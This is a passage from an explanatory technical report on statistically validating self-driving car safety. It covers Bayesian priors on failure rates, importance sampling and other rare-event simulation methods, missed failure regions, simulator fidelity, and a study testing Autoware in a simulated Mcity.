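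With the coarse log, the number is always finite, and after a very long clean record it approaches about 9 billion. With the detailed log, it can be infinite. If the assessor believes that P + Q cannot be zero, but that either P or Q alone might be, then a good monitor might be one that never misses a danger and whose only errors are needless interventions. One missed danger rules out that monitor, so under the worst-case prior the confidence falls to zero and no amount of further success restores it.

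If the assessor can justify a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of mistake, the number of further decisions needed is finite again but can still be huge. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and one mistake, an assessor using the detailed log needs about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse log. The coarse log does not show that the mistake was of a type that a good monitor might almost never make.

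The thousandfold gap appears only after extremely long records. After 69 million correct decisions, the same formulas give requirements that differ by about 5%. The infinite requirement can arise after a record of any length, but it depends on a particular belief. Evidence about similar monitors could correct that belief, for example by showing that every known design makes both types of mistake. Salako and Muhammad also describe their reliability targets as illustrative and do not translate them into accident rates for a whole car.

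When the log is coarse, they propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and report the lowest. Two failures, for example, can be split in three ways.

They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about it, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as a failure-free record grows, then falls towards zero. A monitor with an unacceptable failure probability can still go a very long time without failing if easy conditions tend to persist, and this eventually becomes the worst-case explanation for the record.

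### Does the prior do the work?

In the worked case, the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the road test multiplies them by only 2.1, so most of the 95% confidence comes from the prior. The short test is weak because a car exactly at the human death rate has a 47% chance of completing the 69 million miles without a death, compared with a 5% chance of passing the classical test.

The result still holds if the prior is correct. Suppose that of 1,000 designs, 900 have reached the goal and 100 are just over the limit. About 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones pass, so 5% of the certified designs are unsafe, as claimed. If the assessor was overconfident and only 500 designs have reached the goal, 32% of those that pass are unsafe, and the 69 million miles of testing would not reveal the error.

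Past failures give some reason to worry about relying on earlier evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out that, despite expensive development and checking, early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a safety assessment can go wrong.

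The reply is that the classical calculation ignores evidence that everyone agrees is relevant. It treats a car with a thoroughly verified emergency-stop system the same as a car without one. It also needs a prior if people read its 95% confidence as the probability that the car is safe. Zhao and colleagues found that a uniform prior, which treats every death probability per mile between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives the same required mileage as the classical calculation to within one mile. That prior implies a 90% chance that the car kills someone at least once every ten miles on average, which nobody believes of a car that is ready for the road.

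Both sides have a point, and they disagree about whether anyone can justify a figure like 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed the same checks and counting how many proved free of dangerous faults. An assessor with no prior opinion would need eight such systems, all free of dangerous faults, to reach 90%. Each would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show this, and among robotaxis only Waymo's has come close. Popov and colleagues propose deriving the prior from a model of how often road hazards occur and how often the car's perception misses them, since these events are common enough to measure. The prior then depends on how well the model represents the ways such misses lead to crashes.

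Prior confidence is easier to justify for a simple emergency-stop system, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods and have experience with many comparable devices. For a neural network that drives the whole car, 90% confidence in a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers currently rests more on hope than on evidence. A regulator could still accept a prior if the developer has to state it before the test, document the evidence for it, and show how the required mileage changes if the prior confidence is lower. If the evidence supports 80% confidence instead of 90%, the required mileage rises from 69 million to 144 million miles, which is still about half the classical requirement.

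## Can simulation reach the target with fewer runs?

In simulation, a tester can choose the situations a car meets instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles on one trip in 10,000, and the software hits one such pedestrian in ten and never fails otherwise, so the failure probability per trip is μ = 10⁻⁵. Naive Monte Carlo, which samples trips as often as they occur in traffic, needs about 9.6 million runs to measure μ to within 20% at 95% confidence. A tester who simulates only the trips with a pedestrian, and divides the share of failures by 10,000, gets the same precision from about 860 runs.

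This is *importance sampling*, which means drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to remove the bias. Here dividing once was enough, but in general each run needs its own weight.

### The weighted average

Let p(x) be the probability density of situation x under the operational distribution. The tester then proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a *sampling distribution* q(x) under which failures are more common.
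2. Draw n situations from q and run the system in each.
3. For each situation, calculate the *likelihood ratio* w(x) = p(x)/q(x). A situation drawn a hundred times as often as it occurs in use has a weight of 1/100.
4. Record the output Z = w(x) if the system failed and Z = 0 if it did not.
5. Report the average output as the estimate μ̂.

This estimate is unbiased because q cancels. If S is the set of situations in which the system fails, then

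E[Z] = ∫_S [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx = ∫_S p(x) dx = μ.

The calculation works for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of being drawn, as long as the tester can calculate the ratio of p to q.

Every such q gives the right answer on average, but the spread of the outputs can differ enormously from one q to another. Reaching a relative error of ε at 95% confidence takes about 3.84·V/ε² runs, where V is the relative variance of Z. Importance sampling is meant to bring V well below the 1/μ of naive Monte Carlo.

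### A worked example

Suppose a single number X, with a standard normal distribution, describes the situation, and the system fails when X is above 4. Standard tables give the exact failure probability, μ = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Naive Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about 31,600, so measuring μ to within 10% takes 384 × 31,600, or about 12 million runs.

Now draw X from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4. Half of all runs fail, and the likelihood ratio is

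w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x).

A failure at x = 4 counts as 0.000335 and one at x = 5 as only 0.000006, because the new distribution exaggerates the frequency of larger values even more. To find the relative variance, take the average of Z². One factor of q cancels again, which leaves

E[Z²] = ∫₄^∞ e^(8−4x) · p(x) dx = e¹⁶ · P(X > 8) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

V = E[Z²]/μ² − 1 ≈ 4.5.

The test now takes 384 × 4.5, or about 1,700 runs, some 7,000 times fewer than before.

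This number relies on the normal approximation, but a strict guarantee is also practical. No failure in this example can have a weight above e⁻⁸, so dividing every output by e⁻⁸ puts it between 0 and 1. The stopping rule of Gajek and colleagues then applies and guarantees ±10% after about 8,000 runs.

The saving depends on where the tester centres the sampling distribution.

| Centre of the sampling distribution | Relative variance | Runs for ±10% at 95% confidence |
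|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive Monte Carlo) | 31,600 | 12 million |
| 2 | 53 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1,700 |
| 6 | 32 | 12,000 |
| 8 | 11,000 | 4.2 million |
| 9 | 920,000 | 350 million |

A simulation that produces many crashes isn't necessarily good for measuring how often they happen. With the sampling distribution centred at 9, practically every run fails, yet the test is about 29 times less efficient than naive Monte Carlo. In actual use, 89% of failures have X between 4 and 4.5, but this distribution produces such a value only about once in 320,000 runs.

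### Why the ideal distribution is out of reach

There is a sampling distribution with no variance at all. It draws only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use:

q*(x) = p(x)/μ if x is in S, and 0 otherwise.

Every run then fails with a weight of exactly μ, so one run is enough to find μ. But the tester can't draw from q* without knowing which situations are failures, or calculate the weight without already knowing μ, the number the test is meant to find.

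The ideal distribution is still useful to imitate. In the worked example it peaks at x = 4, the most probable failure, and falls off quickly above it, which is why a centre at 4 works well. Someone testing a black box doesn't know where the failures begin, but a tester who knew that they begin exactly at 4 could do much better by drawing 4 plus an exponential random number with mean 1/4. This follows q* so closely that the relative variance is about 0.01, and 21 runs would be enough for ±10% even by Chebyshev's inequality.

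### Does the saving last as failures get rarer?

A method that works at μ = 10⁻⁵ might be useless at 10⁻⁹, so statisticians judge these methods by how their relative variance changes as μ approaches zero.

A method has *bounded relative error* if its relative variance stays below some fixed number however small μ becomes. The number of runs needed for a given precision then also stays bounded. A method has *logarithmic efficiency* if its relative variance grows, if at all, more slowly than any power of 1/μ. Formally, ln E[Z²] / ln μ² must approach 1 as μ approaches 0. For naive Monte Carlo, E[Z²] equals μ, so the ratio is always 1/2.

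If the normal distribution is centred on the failure threshold c, the estimator's relative variance grows roughly as 1.25c. The estimator is therefore logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error, though the growth is slow enough to be harmless.

| Failure threshold | μ | Runs for ±10%, naive Monte Carlo | Runs for ±10%, centre moved to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 284,000 | 1,300 |
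| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 million | 1,700 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 billion | 2,200 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 390 billion | 2,600 |

From the top row to the bottom, failures become more than a million times rarer, but the number of runs only doubles. The exponential version meets the stricter standard.

Whether a method meets either standard depends on the set of failures too. Proving that a sampling distribution is efficient requires some knowledge of where the failures are, and someone testing a real car mostly lacks that knowledge.

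### Finding a sampling distribution from the outside

A tester can learn a good sampling distribution by trial if each run gives a score for how close it came to failure. For a car, the score could be the smallest distance to another road user, which the tester can measure without knowing anything about the software.

The *cross-entropy method* searches a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means, for the member closest to the ideal one, as measured by cross-entropy. It repeats four steps.

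1. Draw a batch of situations from the current distribution and run the system.
2. Rank the runs by their score and keep the most dangerous tenth, or all the failures if they make up more than a tenth.
3. Weight the runs it has kept by their likelihood ratios, and fit a new distribution from the family to them.
4. Stop once the last fit used actual failures. Otherwise return to step 1.

In the worked example, with X itself as the score, the method starts with a centre of 0. The top tenth of the first batch lies above 1.28 and averages about 1.75, which becomes the new centre. In the second batch, the top tenth lies above 3.04, and the weighted fit moves the centre to 3.32. A quarter of the third batch lies above 4, and fitting to these failures gives a centre of about 4.23, with a relative variance of 4.5. Three batches of 1,000 runs and a final test of 1,700 fresh runs would total 4,700,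 and the tester would not need to know where the threshold was.

*Multilevel splitting* uses the same kind of score without any likelihood ratios. It breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. A value above 4 is rare, but one value in ten exceeds 1.28, one in ten of those exceeds 2.33, and so on through 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the values above 3.72 also exceed 4. Multiplying the shares gives

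0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

The tester estimates each share separately. After each level, the tester keeps the runs that got through and makes slightly altered copies of them. The rule for making copies keeps their distribution the same as that of situations above that level in actual use. In a simulation that unfolds over time, the tester can instead save a run's state when it crosses a level and restart it several times with different random events. This requires car software whose state can be saved and restored.

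If all the copies were independent, splitting would take about 73,000 runs to reach ±10% in the worked example. The real number would be higher because copies of the same run resemble one another. Even 73,000 is far more than importance sampling needs, but with splitting the tester does not have to guess the shape of a good sampling distribution. At μ = 10⁻⁹, the same calculation gives about 280,000 runs, compared with 384 billion for naive Monte Carlo.

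Both procedures depend on the score. If the car drives normally until it fails to see a pedestrian, the scores from earlier runs may not indicate which conditions lead to failure. The procedures can also focus on one kind of failure and miss another, a problem discussed in the next section.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) is an early application to a complete driving system. It treats OpenPilot, Comma.ai's commercial driver-assistance system, as a black box and uses adaptive importance sampling to estimate its crash probability under a model of ordinary traffic.

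### Traffic has too many variables

The worked example has one variable, but an hour of driving has thousands, since every nearby vehicle makes a new decision every second or so. Importance sampling works poorly with so many variables. Suppose the tester in the example also shifts ten other normal variables by one standard deviation each, although none of them affects whether the system fails. Each shift multiplies E[Z²] by e, or about 2.72, so all ten multiply it by about 22,000. The relative variance rises from 4.5 to about 120,000, nearly four times that of naive Monte Carlo.

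In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) proposed changing only the few variables that matter and drawing the others from their natural distributions. They proved that this method can handle rare events with many variables if only a small subset of those variables is critical. Traffic seems to meet this condition, because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. They note that about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American road crashes in 2018 came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

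To calculate likelihood ratios, the researchers estimated the natural probability of each driver action from recordings of real driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The recordings contained about 14,000 lane changes on highways in dry daylight. Every second, each simulated driver either changed lanes to the left or right or chose one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking, for a total of 33 possible actions. At critical moments, the simulator made one vehicle more likely to act dangerously. In tests of two driving programs on a simulated highway, this method reached the same accuracy as testing in natural traffic with orders of magnitude less driving.

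Two years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used trained neural networks to control the surrounding vehicles. The training used only data from safety-critical moments, according to the university's news service (Michigan Engineering, 2023). *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a simulator the same group later built, puts the speedup at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

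Michigan drivers have about three crashes per million miles, so measuring such a rate to within 20% takes about 32 million miles of natural traffic. If the claimed gain holds for a car that crashes about as often as a person, the same measurement would take between 320 and 32,000 miles.

### The Mcity test of Autoware

The most recent application is a study by Liu and colleagues (October 2026), with one part on fixed manoeuvres and one on simulated traffic. They tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software meant to drive without human supervision, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The route included an urban main road, intersections with traffic lights, and roundabouts.

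Liu and colleagues generate crashes by letting simulated drivers make human errors, such as failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle. At each moment, the simulator multiplies the natural probability of every possible action by the estimated chance that that action will cause a crash with the car under test. It adds up these products for each vehicle and changes the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest total. Because the tested software is a black box, the estimate comes from a model of how a human driver would respond in its place. If the software behaves very differently from that model, the test becomes slower, but the weights still remove the bias.

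The weight of a whole lap is the product of the likelihood ratios at every moment:

w = ∏ P(action | situation) / q(action | situation).

The simulator makes errors about 3,000 times as likely as normal. In a preprint of May 2025, Liu and colleagues capped the raised probability at 10% for collisions at intersections and 1% elsewhere, so that one type of crash would not crowd out the rest. If a driver at an intersection naturally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making some error, the simulator raises it to 3%. The lap's weight is then multiplied by 1/3,000 if the error occurs and by 0.99999/0.97, or about 1.03, if it doesn't.

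Over about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often.

Liu and colleagues report this estimate without a relative error target or a confidence interval. The interval can't be calculated from the number of simulated crashes alone, because some crashes count far more than others. After 20 critical moments like the one above, a crash in a lap without any raised error would count about 3,000 times as much as a crash in a lap with one raised error. The precision depends on how much the weighted results vary from lap to lap. For 3,500 laps to reach ±20% at 95% confidence, the relative variance of these results can be at most about 36. For ±10%, it can be at most about 9.

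If each lap were one mile long, 3,500 laps under naive Monte Carlo would produce about ten crashes and an error of about ±60%. Reaching ±20% with the same number of laps would require cutting the relative variance ninefold, which is modest compared with the claimed gains of 1,000 times or more.

The missing interval hardly affects the main conclusion, because even if the estimate were ten times too high, Autoware would still crash 100 times as often as human drivers.

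Autoware also crashes too often to show how much importance sampling can help. It crashes every few hundred miles, so about 32,000 miles of natural simulated traffic would have been enough to measure its crash rate to within 20%. Importance sampling is needed mainly for cars that are about as safe as human drivers or safer, and this result does not show how precise it would be for them.

The estimate also covers only part of the system, because the simulator gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users instead of camera images. The crash rate therefore leaves out any crash that a perception failure would cause. The 2025 preprint adds that laps in which the car got stuck did not count. One cause was a fault that appeared when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position. A predetermined list of scenarios could easily have missed this fault, which the developers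 fixed after the testers reported it.

### Fourteen driving skills

The other half of the study tests 14 basic skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. Liu and colleagues built 783 test cases of low, medium and high difficulty, left out those in which no driver could avoid a crash, and ran each case three times. The system fails a skill if it has a collision in any run.

Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and oncoming vehicles that drifted into its lane in 71%, without ever steering aside. It drove very cautiously in most of the skills it passed.

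The 2025 preprint also reports six passes, but not the same six. Four skills changed result:

| Skill | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a vehicle that cuts in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Responding to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | Passed all 53 cases | 7 collisions in 273 runs |
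| Merging into a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | 8 collisions in 120 runs |

The crash rate, the number of laps and the hours of computing are identical in both versions, so the 2026 estimate appears to come from the earlier simulation. If the software changed between the two rounds of skill tests, the crash rate describes the old software. The skill-test results might also have changed because at least some of the test cases are new. Either way, "six out of 14" is a less stable measure of the software than it appears to be.

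The skill test's 95% confidence level mostly expresses how much of the range of situations the cases cover, which differs from its meaning for failure rates. This is because the method of Liu and colleagues counts passing one case as evidence for similar cases, and their worked example assumes that there are no failures near a passed case. The ordinary statistical claim is weaker. Autoware completed 108 cut-in runs without a collision, so if the runs were independent, its average chance of a collision in such cases is below about 2.7% at 95% confidence. If the software collides one time in ten in a particular case, it would still have a 73% chance of completing all three runs of that case without a collision.

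Liu and colleagues also ran both tests on the real track. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving faced a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms, and passed all ten cases, five in each of two skills. A Lincoln running Autoware drove real laps among virtual vehicles and crashed into several of them, much as it had in the simulation. Liu and colleagues present these drives to show that the tests can be done with real cars. The drives are very weak evidence about failure rates. Even if the Tesla's ten cases had been a random sample, ten passes would only have shown that it fails fewer than about 26% of such cases.

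## How can a simulation report a small error and still be wrong?

A tester calculates a simulation's margin of error from the spread of its outputs. But those outputs reflect only the failures that the runs reach, and their weights are only as accurate as the real-world probabilities the tester assumed. If the runs miss a group of failures, or the assumed probabilities are wrong, the estimate can be several times too low while the margin stays at ±10%.

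### A group of failures that no run reaches

In the previous section's example, a system fails when a normally distributed number X is above 4. Importance sampling estimates the failure probability to within 10% in about 1,700 runs.

Now let X describe how late another vehicle pulls out in front of the car, compared with the average. The car crashes if the vehicle pulls out extremely late (X ≥ 4). Because of a software fault that nobody knows about, it also crashes if the vehicle pulls out extremely early (X ≤ −3.6). The true failure probability is

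μ = P(X ≥ 4) + P(X ≤ −3.6) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.59 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.91 × 10⁻⁴.

The tester knows only about the late vehicles and draws X from a normal distribution centred at 4. A run from this distribution falls below −3.6 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so 1,700 runs have about a 1 in 40 billion chance of including a crash with an early vehicle. The tester almost certainly reports about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, with a margin of ±10%, which is about a sixth of the true probability. A million times as many runs would shrink the margin to ±0.01%, but the estimate would still be just as far too low.

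The estimator is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible tests is correct. A run that fell below −3.6 would have a weight of at least e^(8 + 4 × 3.6), or about 5 billion, and the average weight of such runs is about 11 billion. Multiplying this average by their probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 1.59 × 10⁻⁴, exactly the part that is missing. But the average is correct only because about one test in 40 billion gives a failure "probability" of several million, while practically every other test gives an answer that is far too low.

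The strict guarantee from the previous section does not hold either. It requires every failure to have a weight of at most e⁻⁸, which is true only if the system never fails below 4.

### Dominating points

The points 4 and −3.6 are this system's *dominating points*, each the most probable failure within one region of the failure set. Suppose several independent normal variables with equal spread describe the situation, so that situations further from the average one are less probable. A tester who knew the failure set could then find the dominating points as follows.

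1. Find the most probable failure, which is the one closest to the average situation.
2. Draw a flat boundary through it, at right angles to the line from the average situation. The failures on or beyond this boundary belong to this dominating point.
3. If any failures remain on the near side, find the most probable of them and draw a boundary through it in the same way.
4. Stop when every failure lies on or beyond at least one boundary.

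For a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, Arief and colleagues express this as a condition on the set of dominating points. Every failure x must satisfy

(a − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

for at least one dominating point a, and removing any point from the set must break the condition.

A tester who knows all the dominating points can divide the runs among them. Arief and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the resulting estimate is logarithmically efficient, meaning that the number of runs needed grows very slowly as failures get rarer. In the example, the tester draws half the runs from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −3.6. The relative variance is about 6.3, and about 2,400 runs are enough for ±10%. Covering the second region takes only 700 extra runs, but the tester has to know that the region exists.

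The methods for black-box systems do not ensure that samples cover every failure region. If the cross-entropy method fits a single normal distribution, it may settle on one region because the distribution has only one centre. In multilevel splitting, the copies of dangerous runs may seldom cross from one region to another.

### The undetected underestimate

Arief and colleagues prove that the example generalises. In their theorem, X has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester draws from a normal distribution centred at γ. In the example, γ = 4 and k = 0.9.

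- The estimator's true relative variance grows exponentially with γ.
- If the number of runs n grows only as some power of γ, the estimate settles near P(X ≥ γ), which is less than μ. The chance that it lies more than a fraction ε away from this value is at most of the order of γ/(nε²). With similarly high probability, the relative variance calculated from the runs grows no faster than γ itself.

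The simulation therefore looks well behaved to the tester, even though its true relative variance is very high. In the example, the relative variance estimated from the runs is 4.5, but the true value is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, compared with only about 5,200 for naive Monte Carlo.

If k is below 1, the missed region is the more probable one, and the underestimate gets worse as failures get rarer. With k = 0.9, the true failure probability is six times the estimate at γ = 4, 13 times at γ = 5 and 35 times at γ = 6. At γ = 6, the tester would still report a margin of ±10% after about 2,600 runs.

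### Does a missed region always matter?

Four of the researchers behind this theorem have also argued that the usual efficiency standards are too strict. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a low relative variance is sufficient for an accurate estimate but not necessary. A method can have a huge variance because of an event so unlikely that it will never happen in a real test, and the estimate may be accurate as long as that event does not happen.

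Suppose the car's second group of crashes begins at −8 instead of −3.6. These make up only about two in 100 billion of all crashes, so missing them barely changes the estimate. But the relative variance is about 2.8 × 10¹¹, so Chebyshev's inequality would require over 500 trillion runs to get within ±10%, although 1,700 are enough.

Bai and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, *probabilistic efficiency*. A method meets it if the relative error of its estimate shrinks to zero, at any chosen confidence level, while the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, sampling around the most probable failure is enough to meet this standard, provided the method samples around all such failures when several tie for most probable.

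Their experiments support this. In one, a random walk of ten steps fails if its running total ever reaches a limit, which gives ten dominating points. With 10,000 runs around the most probable point alone, they estimated a failure probability of (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸. With the runs spread over all ten points, the estimate was (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸, so including the other points barely changed the estimate and roughly doubled the margin of error. The regions of the other nine points held about 15% of the failure probability, but the simpler method did not miss them because they were close enough for about 0.4% of its runs to reach.

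Another experiment estimated how often random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there were probably many more. The estimates were almost the same with one point as with 41, and they agreed with naive Monte Carlo wherever that was practical.

Some evidence also suggests that many of a program's faults contribute little to its failure rate. A study cited in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) found that over 60% of the faults in some large IBM systems each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

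Someone testing a black box cannot tell whether a missed region is unimportant. The next table shows what a tester would report about three different systems after the same 1,700 runs, centred at 4.

| The system fails if | True failure probability | Typical estimate | True relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ≥ 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ ± 10% | 4.5 |
| X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −8 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ ± 10% | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
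| X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −3.6 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ ± 10% | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The result by Bai and colleagues covers the second system but not the third, because it assumes the tester has found the most probable failure. In the handwriting experiment, they found it with an optimisation that uses the network's structure, which a black-box tester could not do. They acknowledge that testers still need a way to detect whether the remaining points are negligible, and they call the older standards "safer" wherever finding all the dominating points is practical.

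The tester can check the estimate by running some ordinary situations as well. If the tester of the third system also makes 100,000 runs from the operational distribution, about 19 will fail, while the estimate implies about three. This check takes more runs as failures get rarer. Suppose the estimate is one failure per million runs, and the tester wants 95% confidence that missed failures add no more than 10% to it. By the rule of three, this takes 30 million ordinary runs without a failure outside the known region. At one failure per billion runs, it takes 30 billion. To avoid making so many runs, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the failure set. The certified upper bound in the next section relies on such an assumption.

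The Mcity test of Autoware has some protection against missed failures. Its simulator makes the mistakes of surrounding drivers more likely, but many laps still pass without one, and these have weights near 1. A software fault that causes crashes without any such mistake should therefore appear about as often as in natural traffic, but that may be too rare for the test to catch. If each lap were a mile long, a fault that causes one crash per 100,000 miles would have only about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,500 laps, even though that fault alone would give the car more than three times the crash rate of human drivers.

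### When the simulated world is wrong

A simulation can reach every kind of failure and still produce the wrong failure probability if the tester has misjudged how common each situation is. Importance sampling does not correct this, because the likelihood ratios are calculated from the same assumed probabilities.

Estimates of rare failure probabilities are especially sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. For example, a tester might assume that X has a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 1.1.

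| Failure threshold | Failure probability, assumed spread | Failure probability, true spread | Underestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.19 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

At a threshold of 4, a 10% error in the spread of the distribution changes the estimated failure probability by far more than the reported margin of ±10%. The effect grows with the threshold because a small change in spread makes a larger proportional difference further out in the tail, where the rarest situations lie.

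Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measured how often confidence intervals miss the true failure probability when the tester has to estimate the distribution of situations from data. In their example, the system fails when a standard normal number is above 5, and the tester estimates the mean and spread from recorded situations before running an importance-sampling simulation. Ordinary 95% intervals, which allow only for chance variation between runs, contained the true failure probability 1.8% of the time with 100 recorded situations, 6.3% with 1,000 and 19% with 10,000. Importance sampling made the intervals very narrow, but they were centred on the wrong value.

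Their remedy is a form of the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary with different data. The tester creates many alternative data sets from the recorded one, fits a model to each, and calculates the failure probability under each model. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. The tester doesn't need new simulations, because likelihood ratios can reweight the existing runs to fit each model. These intervals contained the true value between 94% and 95% of the time, but they were much wider than the ordinary ones. With 10,000 recorded situations, they were about eight times as wide on average.

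Huang and colleagues also applied the method to a car responding to vehicles that cut in ahead of it, using 12,304 recorded highway lane changes and 100,000 simulated runs. Allowing for the limited data raised the upper limit of the interval for the crash probability by a factor of about 1.5. More simulated runs would not have lowered that limit much, because the remaining uncertainty came from the recordings.

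The amount of real data can therefore matter more than the number of runs. In the original example, with a single threshold at 4, 1,700 runs reduce the simulation error to ±10%, but the tester would need about 62,000 recorded situations to reduce the error from estimating the mean and spread to the same level.

Even this assumes that X follows a normal distribution. Huang and colleagues similarly assume that the true distribution belongs to the family the tester fits. If X instead followed a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and spread, values above 4 would be about 19 times as common. The two distributions are similar near the centre, where nearly all the recorded situations lie.

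### Checking a simulator against real driving

One way to check a simulator is to see whether its simulated human drivers crash as often as real ones. Liu and colleagues did this for the simulated copy of Mcity before testing Autoware in it. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations also closely matched Ann Arbor crash data.

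This is useful evidence, because a simulator that got human crashes badly wrong would be a poor place to test a car. But the total can match because errors cancel out, such as too many rear-end crashes and too few at intersections, so the comparison of crash types matters. Liu and colleagues had no real data for checking the simulator's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at traffic lights.

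A simulator that produces realistic crashes between human drivers may still be unrealistic for an automated car. People may behave differently around one, for example by pulling out in front of it because they expect it to brake. The car may also fail in situations that human drivers handle easily, and those situations rarely appear in the crash data used to check the simulator.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality mainly to the quality of the simulated sensor inputs and the realism of the simulated people. Their Autoware test avoided the sensor problem by leaving out perception. Autoware's laps on the real track also left out perception, and mainly added the physical behaviour of a real car. Liu and colleagues suggest sensor simulation packages for future tests of end-to-end systems, but still consider it a significant challenge to reproduce human driving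 accurately over long periods.

Even a perfect simulator would be hard to validate for rare failures. Suppose a car completes 500 scenarios on the road and 2,000 in simulation without failing. The two results agree, but the road test cannot rule out a real-world failure probability as high as 0.6%, thousands of times higher than a typical target. Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is still no rigorous method for measuring a simulator's fidelity and converting it into a measurable safety risk. As a first step, they propose a formal measure of how well simulated and real test outcomes agree.

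Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review of methods for reducing road testing. They assessed each method partly on whether the reduction can be quantified and whether the method works for a black box. Several looked promising, but all had gaps in the reasoning behind them or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

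### Correcting a simulation with real drives

A tester can use real drives to correct a simulator without proving that it is accurate. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this with *control variates*, a standard way to reduce the variance of an estimate. The tester pairs some real drives with reconstructions of them in the simulator, then simulates many more scenes of the same kind.

Suppose the car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 4.6 metres in the real drives and 5.0 metres in their simulated twins. Across the larger simulated set, the average is 5.4 metres. The real drives therefore involved encounters about 0.4 metres closer than usual, so the tester corrects the real average from 4.6 to 5.0 metres. The simulator overstates every distance by 0.4 metres, but this does not affect the correction, which uses only the difference between the two simulated averages. In general, the tester multiplies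 this difference by a coefficient that depends on how closely the real and simulated results move together.

Combining real drives with simulation works well when their results are strongly correlated. In estimates of the closest distances at intersections, 138 real drives combined with simulation gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone, an 83% reduction in variance.

The tester can measure closest distance on every drive, but a crash almost never happens. If none of the 138 drives includes a crash, they provide no direct evidence of how well simulated crashes predict real ones. Even if the same reduction in real testing applied to crashes, measuring the crash rate to within 20% would take about 16 real crashes instead of 96. At the crash rate of human drivers in Michigan, 16 crashes would take about 5.5 million miles of real driving.

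## What does a certificate against underestimation guarantee?

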